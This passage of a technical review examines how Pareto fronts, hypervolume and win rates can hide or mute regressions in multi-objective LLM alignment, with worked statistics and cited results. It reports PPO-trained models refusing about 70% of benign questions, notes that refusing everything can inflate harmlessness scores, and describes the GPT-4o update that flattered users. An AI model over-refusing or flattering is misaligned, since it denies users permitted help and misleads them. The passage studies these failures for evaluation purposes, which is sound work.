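V is the model's average combined score, V* is the best attainable one, and μ is a positive constant. If μ is small, training can stall far from the best score, at a solution that favours the easy attributes. In this analysis, μ is small when the model rarely gives the best response, when that response has a low combined score, or when the gradient contributions from its tokens cancel out. The analysis gives sufficient conditions for a guarantee, so a small μ allows a stall but doesn't prove that one caused the falls in the Qwen2.5 models.

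### Raising the weight of an attribute that falls behind

During training, Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, monitors the covariance between each attribute's rewards and the amounts by which the update pushes individual responses up or down. If this covariance drops below a target, COVER raises the attribute's weight, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the earlier version of the paper, which called the method CTWA, the target was 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for each of the other attributes. A constant shortfall of 0.1 would have multiplied an attribute's weight by about 1.65 over 100 updates.

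On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, accuracy fell by 0.101 between the peak and final checkpoints with COVER and by 0.149 with linear scalarization. Final accuracy was 0.435 with COVER and 0.358 with linear scalarization. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the share of programs that passed their tests fell by 0.090 with COVER and 0.141 with linear scalarization. Both drops were about a third smaller with COVER. On the easier maths problems of GSM8K, where the attributes already improved together, COVER ended at most 0.02 below linear scalarization on any attribute.

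COVER's higher targets and rising weights also change the trade-off the model is training for. Linear scalarization would probably raise accuracy too if it gave accuracy more weight from the start. COVER improves the front only if it does better than such a run, so linear scalarization with several fixed weights would be a stronger baseline than equal weights alone.

### Hypervolume from step 120 to step 1,200

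Tracking every attribute at every checkpoint takes a lot of work, so some researchers track the hypervolume instead. *APEX* (2026) does this for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with four attributes: legible text, human preference, image quality and aesthetics. It evaluates ten checkpoints, one every 120 steps up to step 1,200, on held-out test prompts, and divides each score by a fixed maximum before computing the hypervolume.

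The reference point for this curve is the model's performance early in training, which is 0.38, 0.81, 0.60 and 0.50 on the four rescaled attributes. *APEX* explains that large initial gains would otherwise inflate the curve and make the later, smaller gains harder to see. To compare finished models, it instead uses the starting model's scores, which are 0.59, 0.835, 0.814 and 0.539.

The early-training point is lower than the starting model on all four attributes. A likely reason is that the training images were generated with 10 denoising steps (the stages that turn noise into a picture), whereas the finished models used 40. The choice of reference point has a large effect on the comparison. The table gives hypervolumes in units of 0.00001. The first column shows the reported values for the final models, and the second shows the values for the same final scores with the early-training reference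 point.

| Final model | From the starting model's scores | From the early-training scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only for legible text | 0 | 19 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.41 | 38 |
| APEX | 4.49 | 89 |

APEX's hypervolume is 10.9 times that of equal fixed weights when computed with one reference point and 2.3 times when computed with the other. The reported ratio over the ten checkpoints is 3.2.

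The model trained only for legible text fell below the starting model on image quality, by 0.01 on a five-point scale, and on aesthetics, from 5.39 to 5.32. Either drop reduces its hypervolume to zero when the starting model is the reference point. If the reference is the early-training point instead, its hypervolume is half that of the equal-weights model and doesn't show the regressions. A cumulative hypervolume can't show a late regression, because adding a dominated checkpoint doesn't change it.

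*APEX* attributes the weak results of equal fixed weights partly to "variance hijacking". Scores for legible text vary much more between images than aesthetic scores do, so they outweigh them in the weighted sum. This agrees with the covariance formula, in which the variance of an attribute's scores helps raise that attribute. The APEX method rescales each attribute's rewards to the same spread within every group of 24 images for a prompt, then adapts the weights during training. Its final model beat the equal-weights model on three attributes but had lower text accuracy (0.83 against 0.88), so neither model dominates the other. Each result comes from a single run.

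The variance of the combined signal, which fell from about 0.40 to 0.28 during the run, also suggests when the attributes stopped improving together. With four rescaled attributes at roughly equal weights, this corresponds to a fall in their average correlation from 0.2 to 0.04. *APEX* interprets the decline as negative covariance near the front, but with these weights the values are consistent with attributes that have become nearly uncorrelated.

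### What has to match before two points can be compared

Like any two models on a plot, two checkpoints have to answer the same prompts under the same response length limit. A shared limit can still distort the comparison. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 60% of maths problems, but a fifth of its correct solutions exceed the limit and break off before the answer. Its measured accuracy is 48%. A later checkpoint that solves 55%, all within the limit, looks 7 points better when it is actually 5 points worse. The risk is greatest in runs that reward conciseness, because response length changes during training.

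Sampling settings also matter, including the temperature, which controls how random the responses are, and the number of responses the model generates before the user sees one. In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N responses and the user sees the one a reward model scores highest.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, found that the ranking of two training methods depended on how many responses were sampled per prompt. Their method, IAMA, trains a model to do well after best-of-N sampling. They compared it with ordinary training on a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, using a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and several sets of weights. IAMA could not outperform ordinary training with one response per prompt, but its Pareto front was ahead with the best of four or eight. They saw a similar pattern with Mistral 7B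 and the best of four. They scored the responses with larger reward models than those used in training.

Their simplest example explains the reversal. Every response is a number y between 0 and 1. One user wants 0 and has the reward 1 − y², and the other wants 1 and has the reward 1 − (1 − y)². Ordinary training with equal weights produces a model that always answers 0.5. Training for the best of two produces a model that gives every number between 0 and 1 equally often. Each user's average reward is then:

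| Sampling | Ordinary training | Training for the best of two |
|---|---|---|
| One response | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Best of two | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Varied responses are worse on average, but they give the selection step something to choose from. Each user gets the 0.83 score only when the selection uses that user's own reward. The responses selected for the first user average 0.83 on the first reward and 0.50 on the second. Plotting the model at (0.83, 0.83) would combine scores from two different sets of responses.

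Comparisons also need to account for KL divergence from the starting model, since a model that moves further can reach higher scores. Takakura and colleagues set a target divergence of 0.1 for every method and every set of weights, instead of fixing the KL penalty coefficient β. During training, a controller raised β by up to 2% per step when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

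Developers can't hold KL divergence equal between the early and late checkpoints of one run, because training usually increases it. They can report it beside each checkpoint's scores, and compare two runs at checkpoints with the same KL divergence instead of the same step number. The units also have to match, because a divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 20 over a 200-token response.

### Testing whether a drop is real

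Once the settings match, a developer can test whether an attribute's score has really fallen. Both checkpoints answer the same prompts, and the developer subtracts the earlier checkpoint's score from the later one's on each prompt. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

Suppose the average difference is −0.08 and the standard deviation is 1.0.

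| Prompts | Standard error | Drop in standard errors | 95% interval for the true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | 1.6 | −0.18 to +0.02 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 3.2 | −0.13 to −0.03 |

The result is inconclusive with 400 prompts because the interval includes zero, but the drop is clear with 1,600. If the true change were −0.08, a test would detect it about 36% of the time with 400 prompts and about 89% of the time with 1,600.

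Pairing the scores by prompt greatly reduces the standard error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across prompts, as the helpfulness scores did in the tests by Tan and colleagues, comparing two separate groups of 400 prompts gives a standard error of 0.14, versus 0.05 for the paired test. The unpaired comparison would need eight times as many prompts to match the paired test's precision.

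Testing many checkpoints produces false alarms. Comparing ten checkpoints with the starting model on four attributes takes 40 tests, and at the usual 5% level about two would look significant even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a drop must be at least about 3.23 standard errors to be significant, so the drop of 3.2 in the table would fall just short.

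Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, as they are for neighbouring checkpoints of one run. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and is never less sensitive. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Choosing fewer tests in advance helps more. If a developer tests only the release candidate against the current model, on four attributes, the threshold is 2.5 standard errors, and the drop of 3.2 easily exceeds it.

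Comparing the final checkpoint with the best earlier one has the same selection bias as an empirical front. With ten equally good checkpoints and 400 prompts, the final one would appear, on average, about 0.05 below the peak. Splitting the prompts into two sets, one to find the peak and one to test the drop from it, removes the bias here too.

Lu and Jiang's peak-to-final drop of 0.149 on MATH-500 is too large for luck of this kind to explain. Even with 50 evaluations of an unchanging model, the peak would be only about 0.05 above the model's true accuracy. The 0.077 difference in final accuracy between COVER and linear scalarization is less certain. It is about 2.5 standard errors if the two models' errors are independent, and that doesn't include the variation between training runs.

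An inconclusive test doesn't show that an attribute has held steady. To show that it has, the developer sets the largest acceptable drop in advance, say 0.05, and checks that the whole interval lies above −0.05. With a standard deviation of 1.0 and a measured difference of zero, this takes just over 1,500 prompts, and it takes more if the measured difference is slightly negative.

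## Do fronts reveal regressions that a single win rate hides?

Some attributes can fall during training while others rise, and a statistical test can confirm the fall only if someone has scored that attribute separately. A developer who compares two checkpoints by win rate alone can miss a serious loss on a small group of prompts, because the win rate combines all the results into one figure.

### A 56% win rate that contains a large loss

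Suppose a developer compares a new checkpoint with the current one on 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are risky, meaning that a careless answer could do harm. The judge prefers the new checkpoint's answer on 60% of the ordinary prompts and 20% of the risky ones, for an overall win rate of 56% (540 + 20 = 560 wins). The standard error is about 1.6 points, so the win rate is nearly four standard errors above 50%. The new checkpoint looks ready for release, even though it loses on 80% of the risky prompts.

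*Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a win rate as an average over a distribution of prompts, so the mix of prompts matters as much as the models do. If a share p of the prompts is risky, the new checkpoint's win rate is

win rate = (1 − p) × 60% + p × 20%

The win rate falls to 50% only when a quarter of the prompts are risky. With any smaller share, the new checkpoint appears to be an improvement.

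### How a front can mute the same loss

A front of helpfulness and harmlessness has an axis for the attribute that got worse, but the loss can still look small. On the 900 ordinary prompts, neither checkpoint writes anything harmful, so a judge who compares the answers for harmlessness alone would call them ties. A common convention counts each tie as half a win, as in the formula from *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025):

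adjusted win rate = (wins + 0.5 × ties) / (wins + losses + ties)

The new checkpoint has 20 wins, 80 losses and 900 ties on harmlessness, so its win rate is 47% with each tie counted as half a win. On a plot, that looks close to parity. Average scores can also hide the regression. If harmlessness falls by 1 point on the risky 10% of prompts and stays the same on the rest, the average falls by only 0.1 points.

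| Risky prompts out of 1,000 | Overall win rate | Harmlessness win rate, all prompts | Harmlessness win rate, risky prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.6% | 49.7% | 20% |
| 100 | 56% | 47% | 20% |
| 250 | 50% | 42.5% | 20% |
| 500 | 40% | 35% | 20% |

If the ties are genuine, a test would still detect the drop to 47%. Ties add almost no noise, so the standard error is about 0.5 points and the drop is six standard errors. But some judges have to pick a winner every time. If such a judge picks at random on the ordinary prompts, the expected win rate is still 47%, but the standard error rises to 1.6 points. The drop is then 1.9 standard errors, which is inconclusive.

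Strict tie rules make the loss look even smaller. In the same paper on diffusion language models, the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, and a model wins only if the judge prefers it both times. Any other result is a tie. This protects against judges who favour whichever answer comes first, but it moves every win rate towards 50%. If it turned half of the 100 decided comparisons into ties, the harmlessness win rate would be 48.5%.

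In one control test in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), two models tied whenever both of their answers passed a benchmark's tests. Most comparisons were ties, so Gemini-3-Pro's win rate against the small model Gemma-3-4B was only about 13% to 14%. That win rate counts only outright wins. If ties counted as half a win, the same figure would mean that Gemini-3-Pro lost most comparisons.

### Which prompts each attribute needs

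Harmlessness should be scored on prompts that could realistically elicit a harmful answer. In the example, that gives 20%, far below parity. Helpfulness should be scored mainly on ordinary prompts, because a high helpfulness score on risky ones may only mean that the model complied. The two axes can use different prompt sets, as long as all the models answer the same prompts on each axis.

A model can raise its harmlessness score on risky prompts by refusing everything, so developers also need to count refusals on benign questions. They should label each prompt risky or benign before they see any answers. If they label a prompt risky because the new checkpoint answered it badly, they will find a regression whether or not one exists.

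Sorting the prompts also makes the win rate more informative. In this example, pooling ordinary and risky prompts hides the regression. Reporting separate win rates, 60% on ordinary prompts and 20% on risky ones, reveals it without a harmlessness model or a front.

### Separate win rates from human judges

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (Liang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports separate win rates for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its method, which is related to weight interpolation, uses DPO to train a helpful model and a harmless one, then trains an unhelpful model and a harmful one by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the data. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a difference that represents helpfulness, and subtracting the harmful model's from the harmless model's gives one for harmlessness.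 The method adds both differences to the starting model. The paper calls each difference a "preference vector", which is unrelated to the list of attribute weights with the same name.

The human evaluation used ten sets of questions, each with five about helpfulness and five about harmlessness. At least four people ranked four models' answers to each question. The table adds two pooled win rates, calculated from the paper's figures, to show how the results look as a single number. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness under a limit on harm, and BFPO is a variant of DPO that ranks responses on both attributes at once.

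| Method | Helpfulness questions | Harmlessness questions | Pooled, half of each | Pooled, 90% helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 38.4% | 58.6% | 48.5% | 40.4% |
| Safe-RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% | 43.4% | 34.1% |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% | 43.2% | 50.5% |
| Parameter differences | 77.5% | 52.2% | 64.9% | 75.0% |

When half the questions test helpfulness and half test harmlessness, Safe-RLHF and BFPO tie, although each leads by about 21 points on one attribute. When 90% of the questions test helpfulness, as in the 1,000-prompt example, a developer who replaced Safe-RLHF with BFPO would see the win rate rise by 16 points and miss a 21-point fall on harmlessness. With 50 questions per attribute, the standard errors are roughly 3 to 5 points, so the 21-point gaps are probably real, but the order of the top three methods on harmlessness is uncertain.

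Liang and colleagues also added a third difference, for psychologically supportive answers, to their LLaMA-3.2-3B model. Its score for such answers rose from −1.92 to 6.49. But helpfulness fell from 1.39 to 1.04, harmlessness from 3.59 to 2.91, and honesty from −1.17 to −1.86, which is below the starting model's −1.58. An equally weighted sum of the four scores would have risen from 1.89 to 8.58 despite these losses.

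### A regression that two axes missed

In one case from the same study, the front hides the regression. Liang and colleagues repeated their method with PPO in place of DPO and scored both versions with one reward model for each attribute. They then checked how often the models refused benign factual questions from TruthfulQA, using GPT-4o to judge refusals.

| Starting model | Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Benign questions refused |
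|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | DPO | 1.385 | 3.585 | 16.4% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | PPO | 1.888 | 5.475 | 70.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | DPO | 2.003 | 3.250 | 10.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | PPO | 2.474 | 5.926 | 69.8% |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 1.342 | 2.465 | 26.3% |
| Mistral-7B | PPO | 0.317 | 3.110 | 82.5% |

On both LLaMA models, the PPO version dominates the DPO version, so a plot of helpfulness and harmlessness would show PPO as an improvement for every user. But the PPO version refuses about 70% of the questions it has no reason to refuse, perhaps partly because some harmlessness models reward needless refusals. The Mistral-7B result is easier to spot because helpfulness falls too.

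### Where RACO's fronts and win rates disagree

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both fronts and win rates for the same models. Its method, RACO, trains directly on preference pairs for each attribute. At each step it averages the attributes' gradients using the user's weights, then adds a correction that favours whichever attribute the update would help least. Without a cap, this correction can favour that attribute too much. In one of the paper's examples, the user gives two attributes weights of 0.05 and 0.95, but the correction puts 0.69 of its own weight on the first. RACO caps each attribute's share of the correction at the user's weight, which reduces 0.69 to 0.05.

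Chen and colleagues tested RACO on BeaverTails with base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. For the fronts, two reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. For the win rates, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of DPO loss weighting and AMoPO, which adjusts the weights on the preference losses during training. GPT-5.1 was instructed to put harmlessness before helpfulness. RACO did better on the fronts for all four models. For the Qwen base model and the Gemma instruction-tuned model, Chen and colleagues add that RACO was the only method to show a consistently balanced improvement.

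The win rates for those two models are much less favourable.

| Weight on helpfulness in training | Qwen3-4B-Base, against loss weighting | Qwen3-4B-Base, against AMoPO | Gemma3-4B-Instruct, against loss weighting | Gemma3-4B-Instruct, against AMoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.8% | 43.4% | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| 0.5 | 64.5% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 47.0% |
| 0.8 | 53.6% | 54.2% | 54.8% | 63.9% |

RACO's win rate fell below 50% in six of the 24 comparisons across all four models, and all six are in this table. Chen and colleagues explain that when harmlessness has a high weight in training, RACO is slightly less harmless than its rivals but much more helpful. A judge who puts harmlessness first mostly sees that RACO is less harmless. The win rate here hides RACO's advantage in helpfulness, while the front shows both differences.

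The judge also applies the same priorities to every model, whatever it was trained for. A model trained with 80% of the weight on helpfulness is still judged on harmlessness first, so the win rate doesn't show whether its intended users would prefer it.

The disagreement is weaker than it first appears. All 24 win rates can be written as a number of wins out of 83, counting a tie as half a win, so the judge probably compared answers to only 83 prompts. With that many prompts, the standard error is about 5.5 points, and RACO's lowest win rate, 43.4%, is only 1.2 standard errors below 50%. The six low win rates are consistent with a small loss for RACO, but also with no difference. Nine of the 24 win rates are more than two standard errors above 50%.

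### Wins bought with length

Splitting the prompts by risk does not help when a change affects all of them. Suppose a new checkpoint's answers are no better than the old one's, but are longer on 80% of prompts and shorter on the other 20%. If the judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the new checkpoint's win rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. This matches the win rate in the 1,000-prompt example, even though this time nothing has improved.

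In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) made verbosity an axis in response to evidence that people and language models sometimes prefer the longer of two answers of similar quality. They cite one study in which the average answer grew to 2.5 times its original length over repeated rounds of DPO. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, lets a user ask for more helpfulness and less verbosity.

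They represent a preference as a direction, v = (v₁, v₂), whose squared components sum to one. A component can be negative, unlike an ordinary attribute weight:

reward = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

Suppose one answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 60 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness, with v = (1, 0), prefers the longer answer. A user who also dislikes verbosity, with v = (0.8, −0.6), prefers the shorter one, because it scores 48 − 24 = 24 and the longer one scores 56 − 36 = 20.

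Wang and colleagues train Mistral-7B by drawing a random prompt and direction, generating several responses, and keeping the one with the highest reward. They fine-tune the model on the kept responses, with the direction written into the prompt, and repeat the process. They report that the model could trade helpfulness against verbosity while remaining competitive with DPO. On a plot of these two attributes, the checkpoint with longer but equally good answers would move along the verbosity axis and stay level on helpfulness, unless the helpfulness model favours long answers. A later method in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two axes.

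In 60% of the 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries that Chen and colleagues used, the summary that people judged better was also the longer one. Longer summaries may cover more of the post, so this doesn't prove bias, but training on quality labels alone will tend to lengthen the summaries. With Llama3.1-8B and 80% of the weight on quality, loss weighting, AMoPO and RACO all improved their quality scores, but only RACO also improved its conciseness score. These scores measure how strongly a model prefers the better of two existing summaries, so they don't show how long its own summaries were.

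Response length can also change without being rewarded. In *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), three models trained on different attributes all came to prefer longer responses. In an early version of the experiment, their shared change had a correlation of 0.53 with the difference in length. One model's training reward had a correlation of only 0.02 with length.

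Another remedy is to correct the win rate itself. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) uses a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. In the example above, a perfect correction would bring the 56% win rate back to 50%. Length control corrects only for a bias that researchers already know about, and adding a verbosity axis has the same limit.

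### How strong the evidence is

The arithmetic shows that a win rate can hide a regression, but not how often that happens. Liang and colleagues provide the best measured case, but they compared different methods, not earlier and later checkpoints. The evidence from RACO is too noisy to settle much. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) warns that a leaderboard can make two models look alike when their underlying preferences differ. It studies what the models themselves prefer, so it supports only the general point about averages.

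The closest thing to a real test is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its evaluations generally looked good before launch, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

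In this case, users' overall approval hid a serious regression, as critics of the single win rate would expect. But OpenAI's separate evaluations for maths, coding, personality and safety did not reveal it either, because none of the launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. A front would have helped only if sycophancy had already been one of its axes. OpenAI has since said that it is adding a sycophancy evaluation.

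No published study seems to directly test whether fronts catch regressions that win rates miss. Such a test would train several copies of a model to give harmful answers at known rates, along with a control copy without the regression. Researchers would compute a win rate and a front for each copy from the same number of judgments, then measure how large a regression must be for each method to detect it and how often each gives a false alarm on the control. The test should also include a regression in some quality that no axis measures, since the GPT-4o update failed in that way.

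### The case for a single win rate

A judge who compares whole answers can react to anything in them, including qualities that no attribute model measures. For example, the front of helpfulness and harmlessness did not reveal that the PPO models refused 70% of benign questions, but an ordinary win rate on those questions would have shown a problem. Suppose a judge always prefers an answer to a refusal and otherwise picks at random. If the two models' refusals are independent, the PPO version of LLaMA-3.1-8B would win only about 20% of benign questions against the DPO version.

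A win rate also requires someone to decide how to weigh the attributes against each other, which a front leaves for later. The judge's instructions are one place to do this. In RACO, readers can at least see that the instructions to the GPT-5.1 judge put harmlessness first, but not how much more it counted.

A single win rate also needs fewer comparisons. Estimating it to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,070. Doing this for four attributes on separate prompts takes about 4,300, or about 6,900 with a Bonferroni correction for the four tests. This advantage shrinks when a regression is concentrated in a known group of prompts. In the 1,000-prompt example, 30 comparisons on risky prompts would typically put the new checkpoint 3.3 standard errors below parity, which is a clearer warning than 1,000 mixed comparisons give.

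### Reporting both

An obvious way to show regressions that a win rate hides is to report the separate attributes alongside it. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* does this with a length-controlled win rate and accuracy on general benchmarks. For each method, it lists the accuracy at the highest win rate and the win rate at the highest accuracy, so a reader can see how much accuracy a developer would give up by choosing a model on win rate alone.

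Reporting both the win rate and the front is most useful when the two disagree. If the win rate rises while harmlessness on risky prompts falls, the developer knows to investigate harmlessness. If the win rate falls while every attribute holds steady or improves, as would probably happen with the PPO models on benign questions, the answers have got worse in some way the attributes don't measure, and someone should read a sample of them. The GPT-4o update would have passed both checks, so developers still need open-ended testing by people.

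Two reports also give a developer more room to choose the result it wants. To prevent this, the developer can set the rule before seeing any scores. For example, it could require a new checkpoint to win more than half of the ordinary prompts and lose no more than 5 points on harmlessness or needless refusals, then use the win rate to choose among the checkpoints that pass. The developer still has to judge how much each attribute matters when it sets the acceptable losses, but it does so openly, and a 56% win rate can no longer make up for a collapse on the risky prompts.

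## How does the choice of attribute models shape the front?

Every coordinate on a Pareto front depends on the attribute model that assigns it. Two teams can plot the same language models on axes called helpfulness and harmlessness and get different fronts because they used different attribute models. A rule that a new checkpoint may lose at most 5 points on harmlessness also depends on the model that assigns those points.

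### Units work like weights

As the first table of invented models showed, doubling one attribute's scores can change which model leads under equal weights, but not which models dominate others. Suppose model A scores (2, 1) on two attributes and model B scores (1, 1.8). With equal weights, A leads by 3 to 2.8, but if a new attribute model doubles the second scores, B leads by 4.6 to 4. Doubling the second scores has the same effect on the ranking as changing the weights from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/3 and 2/3. Multiplying the second scores by any factor above 1.25 reverses the order.

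During training, the attribute whose scores vary most has the most influence on the weighted sum. *Two is better than one* (2026) measured this in a method that trains on two rewards at once, cluster voting and self-certainty. Cluster voting lies between 0 and 1, while the scale of self-certainty depends on the size of the model's vocabulary. When the rewards were added first and rescaled afterwards, self-certainty dominated the training gradient by roughly a factor of ten, and accuracy suffered. The paper fixed this by rescaling each reward separately before adding them, subtracting the average for each group of responses to the same prompt and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This follows a method called GDPO, which *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits with keeping different combinations of rewards distinct.

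In a made-up example of what "distinct" means, four responses each make a tool call, and two checks score each response 1 or 0, one for correctness and one for format.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Add, then rescale | Rescale, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct call, bad format | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Wrong call, good format | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Wrong call, good format | 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
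| Wrong call, bad format | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

Adding the attribute rewards before rescaling gives the top three responses equal scores. Rescaling each attribute's rewards first ranks the correct call highest, because only one response in the group was correct while two had good format. Separate rescaling therefore also weights the attributes, favouring rare successes. When responses barely differ on an attribute, dividing by a tiny standard deviation can turn noise into large differences.

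Min-max scaling uses a fixed range instead:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Gupta and colleagues scaled all their rewards linearly to roughly 0 to 1. This scaling needs a known range, and one outlier can widen that range. If nearly all harmlessness scores lie between 0 and 4 but one response scores −16, the range grows from 4 to 20 and the differences among the other scores shrink to a fifth of their size.

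Attributes rated on the same scale can still have unequal influence on the total. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released a dataset of about 21,000 responses that people rated from 0 to 4 on five attributes. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.27 for helpfulness and 0.70 for complexity, so with equal weights, helpfulness would move the total almost twice as much as complexity.

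### Transforming scores before averaging them

So far, we have only shifted or stretched each attribute's scores by the same amount for every response. This can't change the order of two models on that attribute, but other transformations can. Suppose model C scores 0, 0, 0 and 9 on four prompts, and model D scores 2 on all four. C has the higher average, 2.25 against 2, but if we cap every score at 3 before averaging, C's average falls to 0.75 and D's stays at 2.

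| Treatment of each score | Model C | Model D | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 2.00 | C |
| Min-max, with a range of 0 to 9 | 0.25 | 0.22 | C |
| Cap at 3 | 0.75 | 2.00 | D |
| Rank among all eight responses | 0.36 | 0.64 | D |
| Log-sigmoid with a reference of 2 | −1.60 | −0.69 | D |

If the two models tie on every other attribute, C dominates D under the first two treatments and D dominates C under the other three. The capped version is closer to what a judge would report, because D gives the better answer on three out of four prompts. The Bradley–Terry formula also gives some reason to distrust the 9, since a lead of 3 points already means a 95% chance of being preferred and people would notice little difference at a lead of 7.

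Lee and colleagues use a softened rank to decide which preference vectors MAESTRO should practise. In a batch of B responses, response j gets the score

rank score of j = [σ(τ(r_j − r_1)) + … + σ(τ(r_j − r_B))] / (B − 1), leaving out j itself

Here σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula and τ sets how sharp the comparison is. When τ is very large, the score is the share of other responses that j beats, with ties counting half, as in the table. When τ is small, the score is nearly linear in the original reward, so an attribute with a wider spread regains its extra influence. They tried τ from 0.5 to 5 and found small differences between the fronts. Replacing the rank with min-max scaling also changed the fronts little. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the rank only guides the choice of preference vectors.

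Ranks discard the size of a failure. If one model has harmlessness scores of 1, 1, 1 and −20 and another has four zeros, the first has the higher average rank, 0.64 to 0.36, despite its one disastrous answer.

The log-sigmoid in the last row of the table treats such failures differently. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive it from a definition of a good response: one that people would prefer to a chosen reference response. If r is the response's reward and r_ref is the reference's, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the probability of being good at σ(r − r_ref). They want training to multiply each response's old probability by its probability of being good. Since KL-penalised training multiplies it by e^(reward/β), with β = 1 the reward has to be the logarithm:

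transformed reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

The transformed reward falls almost linearly below the reference, so a very bad answer still lowers the score a lot, and it flattens out above the reference. If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw rewards raises the second response's probability by a factor of 10 relative to the first, while training on transformed rewards raises it by a factor of 1.01. In the example with the disastrous answer, the first model scores −5.2 and the second −0.7 when the reference is 0.

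Transformed rewards also combine differently from raw rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both, because the second response's very high harmlessness makes up for its weak helpfulness. The transformed rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability that a response beats the reference on both attributes. That probability is 81% for the first response and 45% for the second, so training favours the first by a factor of 1.8. These joint probabilities are correct only if judgments of the two attributes are independent for a given prompt and response.

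To test this, they trained a small PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On single attributes, transformed rewards beat raw rewards at every level of KL divergence. Models trained with transformed rewards also relied less on patterns that the reward models overvalued, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. With both attributes combined, transformed rewards beat the best of nine weighted sums. But a response counted as a win only if it beat the starting model's median on both attributes. The transformed sum rewards something close to this and a weighted sum does not, so part of the advantage comes from the choice of test.

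The transformation doesn't remove the need to choose weights either. Lowering the reference for one attribute makes its reward flatten out sooner, which shifts training towards the other attribute. When training for helpfulness alone, the reference was the 85th percentile of rewards for the starting model's responses to each prompt. When training for both attributes, the helpfulness reference was lowered to the 75th percentile and the harmlessness reference was set to the median, after the weighted sum was found to work best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness.

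Any nonlinear transformation of the scores also needs zero to mean the same thing on every prompt, which isn't true of Bradley–Terry reward models. Adding 5 to all of such a model's scores on one prompt would turn scores of 1 and 3 into 6 and 8, and a cap at 3 would then make them equal. In an ablation, applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 on every prompt did worse than raw rewards, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. Attribute models that predict ratings, such as those trained on HelpSteer2, avoid the problem because 0 means the same rating on every prompt.

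### How much conflict comes from the scorers

A front needs attributes that conflict, and researchers can observe the conflict only through the attribute models. The table gives all of Lee and colleagues' agreement rates, including those for a second scorer of summary quality. It also gives the rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

| Prompts | Attribute models | Pairs in the same order | Rank correlation |
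|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| BeaverTails | Humor, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Anthropic's data | Humor, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality (GPT-2), faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality (DeBERTa), faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.185 |

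Humor and helpfulness conflict partly because of length. Lee and colleagues note that their humor classifier favours brief, casual replies over long explanations. In MAESTRO's prompt, they describe humor as keeping it brief and helpfulness as giving a thorough, detailed answer. The two might conflict much less if the classifier could recognise humor in long answers.

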